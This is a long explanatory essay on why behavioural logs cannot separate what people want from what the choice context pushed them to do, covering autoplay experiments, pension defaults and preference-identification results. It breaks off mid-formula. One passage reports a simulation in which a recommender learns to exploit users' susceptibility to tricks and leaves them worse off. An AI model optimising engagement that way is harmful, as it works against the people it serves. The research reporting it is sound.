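# Missing control groups and contextual confounds in the behavioural data that train predictive models

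## What behavioural data record and what a control group would add

Behavioural data are records of what people did, such as clicks, purchases, viewing time or ratings, that engineers use to train predictive models. Video platforms, online shops and social networks use them to train recommender systems, which pick the few items a person will see from a large catalogue. Chatbot developers use people's ratings and comparisons of earlier answers to train reward models, which score new answers. These models predict what a person will do, and their operators usually hope that the predictions also indicate what the person wants. Behaviour is a less reliable guide to what people want when something in the setting pushed them towards one option. An experimenter would look for such an influence by comparing people exposed to it with similar people who were not. The records that platforms routinely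 collect seldom contain that comparison.

### How a recommender turns records into predictions

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a model that proposes candidate videos to YouTube viewers. Each training example includes roughly the last hundred videos in a viewer's history, with details such as how long the person watched each one. The video the viewer clicked next is the correct answer, and training adjusts the model to give that video a higher probability. The engineers give each click a handcrafted reward score and sample the training examples according to that score. One version of the model trains on about 250 million examples a day.

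To test the model, the engineers take records from the day after the training period and check how often the model's top ten guesses include the video the viewer actually watched. They then run live trials. When they added the new model's suggestions to the pool of candidates for long videos, views rose by 0.80% and a satisfaction measure by 0.06%, compared with a version of the old system whose pool was equally enlarged.

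The model can predict clicks whether or not people choose what they want. It could do so just as well if half the clicks were accidental, as long as the accidents followed a pattern. Engineers introduce the assumption that people choose what they want when they treat the clicked video as the correct recommendation, and again when they count a rise in clicks as an improvement. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) finds the same assumption in how the field evaluates its systems, where the standard accuracy measures treat behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. YouTube's reward score and satisfaction measure weaken the assumption but don't remove it, since the model still predicts something a viewer did. A later YouTube design, *Token Factory* (2026), keeps the next video as the target and reports, among other results, a 0.05% gain in "Satisfied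 Watch Time".

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with an imaginary smart pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so she keeps only a few small bags in the house. When the bags get eaten, the pantry orders bigger ones, and then more of them. Its predictions of what she will eat are excellent, but she eats far more Doritos than she wants to. This would suit an operator whose aim was to sell snacks, but it is a problem for one who wants to serve the owner's preferences and has data only on her eating.

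### Two meanings of preference

Economists distinguished revealed from considered preferences well before recommenders became common. A revealed preference is what an observer infers by assuming that people choose what they want. A considered preference is what a person would want on informed reflection. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call a person's true interests "normative preferences" and observe that economists usually assume these are identical to revealed preferences. This assumption is often harmless, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. It is less safe when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Workers in surveys rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice may reflect a mistake about risk more than a taste for it.

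Beshears and colleagues name five circumstances that make a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Passive choice matters most for behavioural data, because a database has the same entry for someone who considered the default and liked it as for someone who never got round to changing it. People also accept defaults because they believe, sometimes wrongly, that whoever set them was giving advice.

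### The claim about missing control groups

In *Human bias in algorithm design* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues apply this economic argument to algorithms. Without a control group, they write, algorithms are "often blind to contextual influences that misalign preferences and behaviour". In their example, employees save more for retirement when contributions come automatically out of future pay rises than when they cut into present income. An algorithm trained on data from the first arrangement would infer that people prefer to save a lot, and one trained on data from the second would infer that they prefer to save little, even though the employees could have identical wishes in both cases. The example is hypothetical, but such effects can be large. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues discuss, automatic enrolment raised participation in the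 savings plan by 50 to 67 percentage points.

Morewedge and colleagues trace the divergence between behaviour and considered preference to three sources, one of which they call fast thinking. People who lack the time, knowledge or motivation to deliberate rely on habit, association and defaults, and a model that learns from habits can pick up preferences that people no longer endorse. They point out, for example, that most smokers want to quit. Their sentence about control groups comes from this part of the argument.

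Another source is the conflict between wants and shoulds: what is rewarding now and what a person would choose with a longer view. The algorithm's data capture the moment of decision, but not the plan beforehand or the regret afterwards. The remaining source is social norms and the status quo. People use bestseller lists and recommendations to navigate large catalogues. Recommenders need many observations of an item before they can place it well, which favours items that are already popular. The authors suggest that such a system, left uncorrected, would recommend Harry Potter nearly everywhere, including to readers of a French cookbook.

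Their article is a comment that relies on other people's studies and contains no new experiment, so each claim is only as strong as the study behind it. One claim does not match its source. They cite *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) for the claim that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and end up streaming the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends. That study followed 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post company, over four months in 2006. Customers kept "should" films such as documentaries longer than "want" films such as action films. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the worthier one first. The pattern weakened as customers gained experience with the service, which Milkman and colleagues interpreted as people learning about their own impatience. The study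 is good evidence that plans and later choices differ, but it did not examine streaming or how a recommendation algorithm affects that difference.

### What a comparison adds

The choice context is the set of circumstances in which a person chooses, such as the default, the order of the options, time pressure and the layout of the page. Netflix's autoplay is one such circumstance. It is on by default and starts the next episode after five seconds. An experiment on this feature shows how a control group helps measure the amount of viewing due to autoplay.

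For any one viewer, the answer depends on a counterfactual, which is what the same person would have done in the same fortnight under a condition that did not occur. Nobody can observe this. Comparing viewers who have switched autoplay off with viewers who have left it on is no substitute, because of confounders, which are factors that affect both a person's condition and their recorded behaviour. For example, somebody trying to cut down on television may switch autoplay off and watch less, but would have watched less even with autoplay on.

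*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) dealt with this by random assignment. The researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States, excluding anyone who had turned autoplay off before. They randomly assigned 38 to switch it off and 38 to keep it on as a control group, so that the groups differed systematically only in autoplay. After 10 to 17 days, the participants requested their viewing histories from Netflix and shared them with the researchers. Switching autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day, against a baseline of about 50 minutes, and shortened sessions by nearly 18 minutes.

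Both groups watched more during the study than in the six months before it, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix. Without a control group, the researchers would have compared people's viewing before and after they switched autoplay off, and concluded that switching it off makes people watch more. The figure of 21 minutes is rough because the study was short and had few participants, and they knew which setting they had, but the direction of the effect is more certain.

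### Three faults under one name

"No control group" can describe three different states of affairs, and a remedy for one of them may leave the others as they were.

The simplest case is a constant context, in which everyone in the data chose under the same default or layout. A company that enrols all its staff automatically has no record of what they would do otherwise. More data from the same context does not help, as a formal argument can show precisely. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, report that Netflix trains its recommendation model on two trillion behaviour tokens, the units into which it encodes viewers' actions, in every training cycle. Enlarging the core of the model from two million to a billion parameters improved its ranking of what viewers chose next by 22.5% on the least predictable of three kinds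 of task. That is a real gain in predicting behaviour under the contexts Netflix used. Each token also includes information about the context in which the viewer acted, but a feature of the context that is the same throughout the data cannot explain any differences in behaviour. The remedy is to collect some data under a different context.

In other data sets the context varied, but different kinds of people were in different contexts. For example, an analyst might pool records from two firms, only one of which automatically puts part of each pay rise into savings. If that firm also has older and better-paid staff, a difference in savings could come from the arrangement or from the employees. Recommenders create this confounded variation continually, because they use a person's past behaviour to decide what to show that person next. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital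 Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the result as a loop from behaviour to data to algorithm to exposure (what people are shown) and back to behaviour. More variation of this kind would not help. Analysts need variation that is unrelated to the people's characteristics, which random assignment supplies. Where nobody can randomise, they need at least a record of what determined each person's condition, so that they can try to compare similar people.

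Even a perfect experiment can have the third fault, because researchers can randomise the context and still measure only behaviour. The autoplay study shows that the setting changes how long people watch, but its viewing logs cannot show how much people would want to watch on reflection. Participants' questionnaire answers were mixed. Before the study, 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Yet 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and participants later disagreed about whether the convenience of autoplay was worth its effect on their viewing. Having autoplay off is also a choice context, and there is no special reason to think that behaviour in it shows what people are really like.

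Large platforms can easily make this error because they run controlled experiments all the time. YouTube's live trials had a proper comparison condition, but they compared one recommender with another and judged them largely by clicks and views, so a recommender that was better at exploiting a habit would have come out ahead. The remedy is a measure of what people want that does not come from the same behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) makes the philosophical case for such a measure. People have second-order preferences about which of their own inclinations to act on. For example, someone who clicks on celebrity gossip may prefer not to be drawn to it. The paper argues that nobody can infer these preferences from behavioural data, and that a recommender that respected them would almost have to ask its users.

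Morewedge and colleagues call experiments the gold standard for testing whether revealed preferences reflect considered ones. In the experiment they cite, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, these people used Facebook 22% less than before and reported greater well-being. The drop in use suggests that part of the earlier use was habit, but only the users' own reports indicated that they were better off. Self-reports are also limited, and Morewedge and colleagues advise against replacing behaviour with stated preferences altogether, because people often know what they like without knowing why.

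## Why choices from one context cannot separate preference from influence

A streaming service that has autoplay on for every viewer can measure how many go on to the next episode, but it cannot tell from its records how many wanted to. Collecting more of the same records does not help, as an invented example with round numbers shows.

Suppose that 70% of viewers continue when an episode ends. In world A, all of them want to continue. In world B, only 40% of viewers want to continue. The other 60% would rather stop, but autoplay starts the next episode and half of them, or 30% of all viewers, stay for it. The total is again 70%, so the service's logs are the same in both worlds.

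Now suppose that the service switches autoplay off for a randomly chosen control group, and that people without autoplay continue if they want to and stop if they don't. The service can then tell which world it is in, because 70% of the control group continue in world A and 40% in world B.

### One measurement and two unknowns

A model trained on the original logs estimates P(continue | x, d), the probability that a viewer continues given her features x, such as her viewing history, and the choice context d, which here is autoplay on. Preference is a different quantity. Let w be the share of viewers who want to continue, and s the share of the others who stay because of autoplay. Then:

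0.70 = w + (1 − w) × s

World A has w = 0.7 and s = 0, while world B has w = 0.4 and s = 0.5. The equation also holds if nobody wants to continue and autoplay keeps 70% of viewers watching. For every value of w from 0 to 0.7, some value of s fits. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because even unlimited data of this kind would not determine w.

With 1,000 viewers, the service can estimate the share who continue to within about three percentage points, and with a million, to within a tenth of a point. The larger sample makes the left side of the equation more precise, but w can still lie anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

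A larger model with more features might estimate that 90% of viewers continue at midnight and 55% in the early evening. Its predictions would be more accurate, but each group would still have its own w and s. The midnight viewers may be more interested in the series, or they may be too tired to reach for the remote.

Engineers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which are records they kept back from training. These records come from the same service with autoplay on. A model that assumes world A and a model that assumes world B would both give each viewer a 70% chance of continuing, so they would get the same score on any such data. Their predictions differ only for viewing with autoplay off, which the held-out data don't include.

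### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan call tasks of this kind inversion problems. The goal is to infer from behaviour a mental state, such as a preference, that the data do not directly contain. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew want to know how far away an object is. To convert the time into a distance, the crew need the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. They get that speed from physics, and more echo times would not replace it.

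The smart pantry, which kept ordering Doritos for an owner who could not resist them, needs a similar theory of how wishes and temptation together affect what she eats. Without one, it cannot tell whether an empty bag means that she likes Doritos or only that the bag was in front of her. Her own shopping had been a clue to her wishes, because she chose small bags when she was not looking at an open one. Once the pantry took over the ordering, it could learn only from what she ate.

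Their medical example shows how a test can hide the problem. Engineers train an algorithm on radiologists' diagnoses, then test it by comparing its output on new X-rays with a radiologist's diagnoses. Radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, so an algorithm that reproduces a tired radiologist's mistake is scored as correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan knew of no such algorithm that accounted for fatigue, and the training data usually did not include how long the radiologist had been working.

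### Ambiguity when people are rational

The difficulty would remain even if people always chose what was best for them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. These methods usually assume that people choose well given their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they care about the future. Even with this assumption, there are far more unknowns than behaviour can determine. By the survey's count, if a person has ten possible situations and two actions in each, her behaviour provides 10 numbers, but a full description of her requires 211.

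For example, a viewer might watch a dull ninth episode and then the finale. She may have enjoyed the episode anyway, or she may have put up with it to reach the finale. Her viewing record is the same either way, but if the service let her skip ahead, she would skip the episode only in the second case.

Rawat and Rust also show how to construct a reward that fits any behaviour perfectly without explaining it. The analyst sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the autoplay logs, continuing gets log 0.7, or about −0.36, and stopping gets log 0.3, or about −1.20. The standard model, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value, converts these rewards back to exactly 70% and 30%. It would still predict 70% and 30% if the consequences of continuing changed completely, because the rewards only restate the old behaviour.

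The ambiguity is narrower if the analyst already knows how actions lead to new situations and how much the person discounts the future. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 result that, under these conditions, any two sets of rewards that produce the same choices differ only by an amount attached to each situation. The person in effect collects this amount on arriving and gives it back on leaving. These amounts cancel out as long as the environment stays the same, but they may not in a new environment, and the two sets of rewards can then predict different behaviour.

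### When the observer does not know how people err

Psychology could supply the missing theory of how wishes turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could instead learn that theory from behaviour, along with the preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she does in each situation:

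p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that every reward function is compatible with every policy, by choosing a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. A viewer who always plays the next episode might want to watch it, or she might want nothing and press play regardless. She might even want to stop, but be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite. This last explanation can fit anyone's behaviour, because reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

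The proof implies that, whatever an assistant does for this person based on her inferred preferences, some reward function fits everything she did and makes the assistant's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation cannot separate a sensible account of a person from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code. Some absurd accounts are also close to the shortest possible. Any account needs code to generate the behaviour, and specifying that the person wants nothing adds hardly any more.

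They conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account must be longer than the absurd ones, partly because it would need a great deal of detail about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is weaker than the proofs because human behaviour is complicated too, so a long and sensible account could still be the shortest way to generate it. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the exact opposite remains.

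The result depends on what the observer may assume. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer perfect knowledge of the person's policy and environment, far more than any log contains. But they put no restriction on the planner, so they allow planners that nobody would seriously propose as a description of a viewer. The part about simplicity also requires a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The theorem therefore shows that some assumption about how people err has to come from outside the behavioural data, not that people's preferences are unknowable.

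The ambiguity may remain even with a control group, since Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing people in more environments need not remove it. In world B, random assignment establishes that autoplay raises continuation from 40% to 70%. Concluding that 40% of viewers *want* to continue requires the further assumption that people without autoplay do what they want. Many of them might want another episode but not make the effort to find the remote. One participant in the Netflix autoplay experiment liked the feature because it meant not having to leave a comfortable bed to continue watching.

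### Variation that is already in the logs

Real logs seldom come from a single context. Netflix has let people switch autoplay off since 2020, so its records include viewing under both settings. Suppose that, in the invented example, 40% of the viewers who had switched autoplay off went on to the next episode. World B would produce that result, but because viewers choose the setting themselves, it could also occur if autoplay had no effect.

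*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* suggests how such groups form. After the experiment, about half of the participants who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, often because it was convenient. About a third planned to leave it off, and several said the extra step made them more aware of how much they were watching. Other viewers may never find the setting. Netflix offers it only in a web browser, and 92% of the participants typically watched on a smart TV.

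Some natural variation is more useful. If a technical fault disabled autoplay on some devices for an evening, the result would be close to an experiment, provided the owners of those devices were not unusual in other ways. But ordinary logs often do not include the reason for such a change.

The variation must also include the condition of interest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as comments, to learn how acting automatically changes what people do. This can show the direction of the influence. But even comments are partly automatic, so estimating what people would do after full deliberation requires extrapolating beyond the data with a mathematical model of how the influence fades.

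Economists do the same when past data vary too little. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues built a model of how Danes buy and trade cars, estimated it under the existing tax, and simulated lower ones. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off. The model let them evaluate a policy with little precedent in the data, but the result depends on how well the model's assumptions describe car owners. Data from two contexts can reduce this dependence, and estimators exist for such data.

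### What modest assumptions can add

Few people would accept that viewers always act against their own aims, so ruling this out requires only a weak assumption. In the autoplay example, if everyone who wants to continue does so while autoplay is on, w cannot be above 70%. Suppose an analyst also assumes that autoplay keeps no more than a quarter of the people who would rather stop. Then w must be between 60% and 70%, instead of anywhere from 0% to 70%, which rules out World B. But the logs contain no evidence for the figure of a quarter. If the true figure is a half, w is 40%, which is well outside the analyst's range.

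Some assumptions are purely qualitative. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study populations that contain several hidden types of chooser, where an analyst sees only the total choices. They prove that the analyst can recover the share of each type, with minimal prior knowledge of how each one chooses, if and only if the types behave differently enough. This result can help where different motives lead to different choices, but it offers little help with the autoplay logs, because viewers who want the next episode and viewers who merely fail to stop it both let it play.

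Knowing about a bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards close to a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her path.

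Preferences are harder to infer when the observer has to guess the person's bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, works late into the night and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A model that assumes people overvalue the short term might infer that she enjoys writing at night.

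Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness who moved around a small grid. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that each person plans the same way in similar tasks, and also either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows the true rewards in some tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. However, the neural network imitated the planner so inexactly that an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions worked better. More accurate networks could reverse that result, but they would still need the added assumptions.

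Analysts also cannot always check an assumption about error against the choices they want to explain. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that several models of imperfect decision-making are indistinguishable from rational choice. One is Tversky's "elimination by aspects", in which people discard options that lack some feature until one is left. Any pattern of choices it predicts could also come from a model in which everyone picks their favourite option and tastes vary at random. If this second model fits the data well, that therefore does not show that people considered all the options.

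Partial corrections can be useful despite these limits. People click more on search results near the top of the page, even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this tendency with eye-tracking and used the measurements to improve rankings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that this did not require a complete account of the searcher's mind.

### When prediction is enough

Some tasks do not require knowing people's preferences. A streaming service that wants to know how much server capacity it needs tomorrow evening can use the 70% figure as it stands, as long as autoplay stays on and the audience does not change, because viewers use the same capacity whatever their reason for watching. Rawat and Rust also report that some predictions about new situations hold even when several sets of preferences fit the data, because all the sets lead to the same prediction. Analysts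 have to establish this separately for each question.

Chatbot training can likewise work without a full account of what people want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts that training on human comparisons can produce useful behaviour even though the comparisons only partly determine the reward. It warns against treating the learned reward as a measure of welfare without further assumptions about what the reward represents.

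This defence applies less well to recommenders than to server planning, because recommenders use their predictions to change what people see. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that chooses one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, and five to tricks that work on her, such as cliffhangers. Both sets have the same kind of effect on the chance that she finishes the video, but only the preference features affect how much she benefits.

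In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a system that had full information about its users got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them on average 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. A system that started with no information about its users moved towards the same result as it learned from what they watched. When the simulation always recommended the video that best matched a user's preferences, users finished only about 46% of the videos but were about 3 points better off. These effect sizes follow from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they are not estimates for any real platform. Whenever the simulated system started with information only about users' preferences, better predictions of viewing made users worse off, because the system then learned which tricks worked on them.

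## What can be recovered when people are assigned to different choice contexts

In a randomised experiment in world B of the autoplay example, 70% of viewers continue to the next episode with autoplay on and 40% with it off. Neither figure is necessarily the share of viewers who want to continue.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, showed what an analyst can learn from an experiment that assigns people to one of two settings, without assuming that choices in either setting reveal their true preferences. Under four assumptions, the analyst can estimate how many people would choose the same option in either setting, and what those people prefer. Estimating everyone else's preferences requires at least one more assumption.

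### The four assumptions

Goldin and Reck's introductory example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Under an opt-in policy, customers have to give permission, and 40% do. Under an opt-out policy, the company has permission unless customers withdraw it, and 65% don't withdraw it. The figures are invented, but earlier research found a difference in the same direction.

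*Frame separability* means that the default is a frame, something that can change what customers choose but not which option they prefer. A tedious form can also be a frame, if all it does is make one option harder to get. The season is not a frame for someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, because the weather changes which she prefers.

*Frame exogeneity* means that the default a customer faces is unrelated to how she would choose under either one. Random assignment guarantees this.

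The *consistency principle* holds that consistent choosers, the people who would pick the same option under both defaults, prefer the option they pick. Ordinary revealed preference analysis assumes that everyone prefers what they pick.

*Frame monotonicity* means that the default moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Some customers may give permission only when permission is the default, but nobody gives permission only when it is not the default.

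### Counting the people who choose against the default

The company sees each customer under only one default, so it cannot tell which individuals are consistent, but it can still count them. Under opt-in, 40% of customers go against the default and give permission. By frame monotonicity, they would also give permission under opt-out, so they are consistent, and by the consistency principle they prefer to give it. Under opt-out, 35% of customers go against the default and refuse. They would also refuse under opt-in, so they are consistent and prefer to refuse.

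Because the defaults were assigned at random, each group represents all customers. So 40% of customers consistently give permission, 35% consistently refuse, and the remaining 25% follow the default. Of the 75% who are consistent, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to give permission.

In general, let Y(0) be the share who choose an option when the frame pulls away from it, and Y(1) the share who choose it when the frame pulls towards it. Then:

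share of people who are consistent = Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

In the autoplay example, 70% of viewers (40% + 30%) are consistent, and 57% of those (40/70) want to continue. The share of all viewers who want to continue is between 40%, if none of the swayed viewers want the next episode, and 70%, if all of them do.

Frame monotonicity fails if some customers reject whichever option is the default. The formula then wrongly counts them as consistent choosers. Random assignment puts half of them under each default, so the formula counts half as preferring each option, which moves the estimate towards 50%. If the estimate for an option is above 50%, the true share of consistent choosers who prefer it is therefore at least that high.

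### Automatic enrolment in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied the formula to data from a large American health care and insurance company, which Madrian and Shea had studied in *The Power of Suggestion* (2000). Before April 1998, employees joined the company's 401(k), a retirement savings plan, only if they signed up. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically at 3% of their pay unless they opted out. In Goldin and Reck's analysis, 49.1% of employees were in the plan under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out.

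Under opt-out, 14.1% of people left the plan, and under opt-in, 49.1% joined it, so both groups chose against the default. Together these shares give the 63.2% of people who would make the same choice under either default, while the default swayed the other 36.8%. Of the consistent choosers, 49.1/63.2, or 77.7%, prefer to be enrolled.

The study compares employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after it, without random assignment. Goldin and Reck consider the two groups similar, although 48% of the earlier group earned less than $30,000, against 58% of the later one. Madrian and Shea attribute most such differences to the earlier group having been at the company longer.

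Length of service also affects enrolment directly. Madrian and Shea found that 37.4% of the earlier group were in the plan after 3 to 15 months in the job, and 49.4% a year later. The later group's figure of 85.9% is for employees with 3 to 15 months of service. Goldin and Reck therefore seem to have compared groups with different lengths of service. Their sample sizes also suggest this, because adding back the records they dropped gives Madrian and Shea's counts for June 1999.

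With 37.4% in place of 49.1%, the formula implies that 51.5% of employees are consistent and that 72.6% of those, still a clear majority, prefer to be enrolled. Goldin and Reck's original estimate may also be about right for employees with longer service, since Madrian and Shea found that enrolment under opt-out hardly changed after the first month. If it stayed near 86% for another year, comparing both groups at that length of service would give nearly the same estimate.

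Data on who stayed at the company provide a check on the result. Employees keep the company's contributions only after two years in the job, so the plan is worth less to people who expect to leave. The groups with the highest estimated preference for enrolment were also the most likely to be at the company two years later. This suggests that the estimates reflect real differences in what the plan was worth to people, although young and low-paid employees might also have been more impatient.

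### What the swayed employees want

The formula contains no information about the preferences of the 36.8% who followed the default. If none of them wanted to be enrolled, 49.1% of all employees would prefer enrolment, and if all of them did, 85.9% would. Goldin and Reck show how further assumptions narrow this range:

| Added assumption about the swayed employees | Share of them who prefer enrolment | Share of all employees who prefer it |
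|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want enrolment no more often than consistent employees do | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within such groups, the default sways those who care least | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The estimate of 75.0% is lower than 77.7% because low-paid employees were easier to sway and less keen to enrol. The highest-paid employees were 40 percentage points more likely than the lowest-paid to be consistent, and among consistent employees, the highest-paid were 41 points more likely than the lowest-paid to prefer enrolment. This is evidence against the assumption that swayed and consistent employees have the same preferences.

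The estimate of 69.2% comes from a model in which choosing actively takes effort, and people make that effort only if enough is at stake for them. The default therefore sways the people who are nearly indifferent. They divide more evenly between the two options than people with strong preferences do, so only 56.1% of them prefer enrolment.

Madrian and Shea thought that most of the employees swayed by automatic enrolment did want to save and had only put off joining. They noted that enrolment under opt-in kept rising with length of service, and that automatically enrolled employees did not leave the plan later. The rise under opt-in is the better evidence, because staying enrolled could be inertia. After 15 months, 57% of automatically enrolled participants still had both the default contribution and the default investment.

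All five rows assume frame monotonicity. Without it, up to 14.1% of employees could be contrary, and the data would show only that at least 35% of all employees prefer enrolment. Goldin and Reck prove that when frame monotonicity fails, most people can prefer one option while most choose the other under both frames.

### Making the frame weaker

An experimenter can learn what some of the swayed people want by weakening the frame for a random part of the sample. This requires what Goldin and Reck call a *decision quality instrument*, which changes how easily people follow the frame but not what they prefer. The experimenter could simplify the opt-out form to weaken the frame, or strengthen it by making people memorise a ten-digit number while they choose. Time pressure would also work, and researchers have used rushed choices to study what an algorithm learns from them.

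Goldin and Reck illustrate the method by extending their privacy example so that the company randomly assigns both the default and the time customers have to decide. Customers in a hurry behave as before: 40% give permission under opt-in and 65% under opt-out, so 75% are consistent. Among customers with plenty of time, 45% give permission under opt-in and 50% under opt-out, so 95% are consistent.

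The extra time made a further 20% of customers consistent. The share who are consistent and prefer to give permission rose by 5 points, from 40% to 45%. So 5/20, or 25%, of the customers who stopped following the default prefer to give permission, and 75% prefer to refuse.

The results for customers with plenty of time reverse the conclusion about the majority. Among customers in a hurry, 53% of the consistent choosers preferred to give permission, and an analyst might have assumed the same about everyone. Among customers with plenty of time, the figure is 47% (45/95). Since the default sways only 5% of these customers, between 45% and 50% of all customers must prefer to give permission.

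The instrument must not make anyone easier to sway, and it must not affect preferences. Time pressure can violate the second condition, because a viewer in a hurry may prefer a shorter video. If an instrument affects only a few people, the estimate of their preferences will be very imprecise.

Response times may provide similar information without a second intervention. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, start from the well-supported finding that people decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. They also assume that two opposite defaults pull an indifferent person equally hard. That person would then take equally long to accept either default, provided that response times depend on strength of preference in the same way for both options. People with a preference for or against enrolling would accept the default that matches their preference faster than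 that.

The analyst does not know this delay in advance but can find it. At the right delay, the share of one group that has accepted the enrolment default and the share of the other group that has accepted the opposite default add up to 100%. Each share then equals the proportion of people who prefer that option.

Benkert and colleagues tested their method in the October 2026 version of the paper, using data from a vaccination experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech in which a third group had to choose without a default. Their prediction came closer to that group's choices than Goldin and Reck's estimator did. The method may work less well where some decisions are more complicated than others, because people then take longer for reasons unrelated to how much they care. It also can't be used on viewers who let autoplay run, because they make no response that can be timed.

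### Training one predictor per context

Engineers can apply Goldin and Reck's formula to a recommender by assigning the context at random, recording it with every choice, and training a separate predictor on each context. Let f₀(x) be the predicted probability that a person with features x chooses the option when the frame pulls away from it, and f₁(x) the probability when the frame pulls towards it. Then, among people with features x:

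c(x) = f₀(x) + 1 − f₁(x) is the share who are consistent

q(x) = f₀(x) / c(x) is the share of those who prefer the option

Goldin and Reck used linear regression for both predictions, but a neural network could replace it. A single network could also make both predictions if it takes the context as an input and can learn that the context affects some people more than others.

On the service described earlier, 90% of midnight viewers and 55% of early-evening viewers continue when autoplay is on. Suppose that the two groups are equally large, and that 30% and 45%, respectively, continue when it is off.

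Among midnight viewers, 30% + 10% = 40% are then consistent, and 75% of those want to continue. Among evening viewers, 45% + 45% = 90% are consistent, and 50% of those want to continue.

If swayed viewers want to continue as often as consistent viewers who watch at the same time of day, then 62.5% of all viewers want to continue. Applying the formula to evening and midnight viewers together would give 58%, because most consistent viewers watch in the evening. The service should trust its evening estimate more than its midnight estimate, because without the added assumption, the share who want to continue could be anywhere from 45% to 55% in the evening and from 30% to 90% at midnight.

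The predictors must produce accurate probabilities, not just rank videos in the right order, because the formula adds and divides those probabilities. The division also makes errors larger wherever few people are consistent.

Engineers can partly check frame monotonicity by looking for groups in which f₁(x) is below f₀(x). Goldin and Reck did this with the pension data and found higher enrolment under opt-out in every group. The check could still have missed a few contrary employees among a larger number who followed the default.

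Real pages frame a choice through many features at once, such as the order of the options and the default. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in their *Online Appendix* that an analyst can compare the combination in which every feature pulls towards an option with the one in which every feature pulls away from it. This works if each feature always pulls in the same direction, whatever the other features are. The consistent choosers are then the people who would pick the same option under every combination, and there may be fewer of them than when only one feature varies.

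### How many people the experiment needs

An experiment must be large enough to detect the difference between its arms, the groups given different contexts. If a share p of the n people in one arm choose an option, the sampling variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. The difference between the shares in two arms of equal size has about twice that variance if the shares are similar.

Experimenters commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, using a test that reports a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists. For this, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error:

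δ = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of people in each arm:

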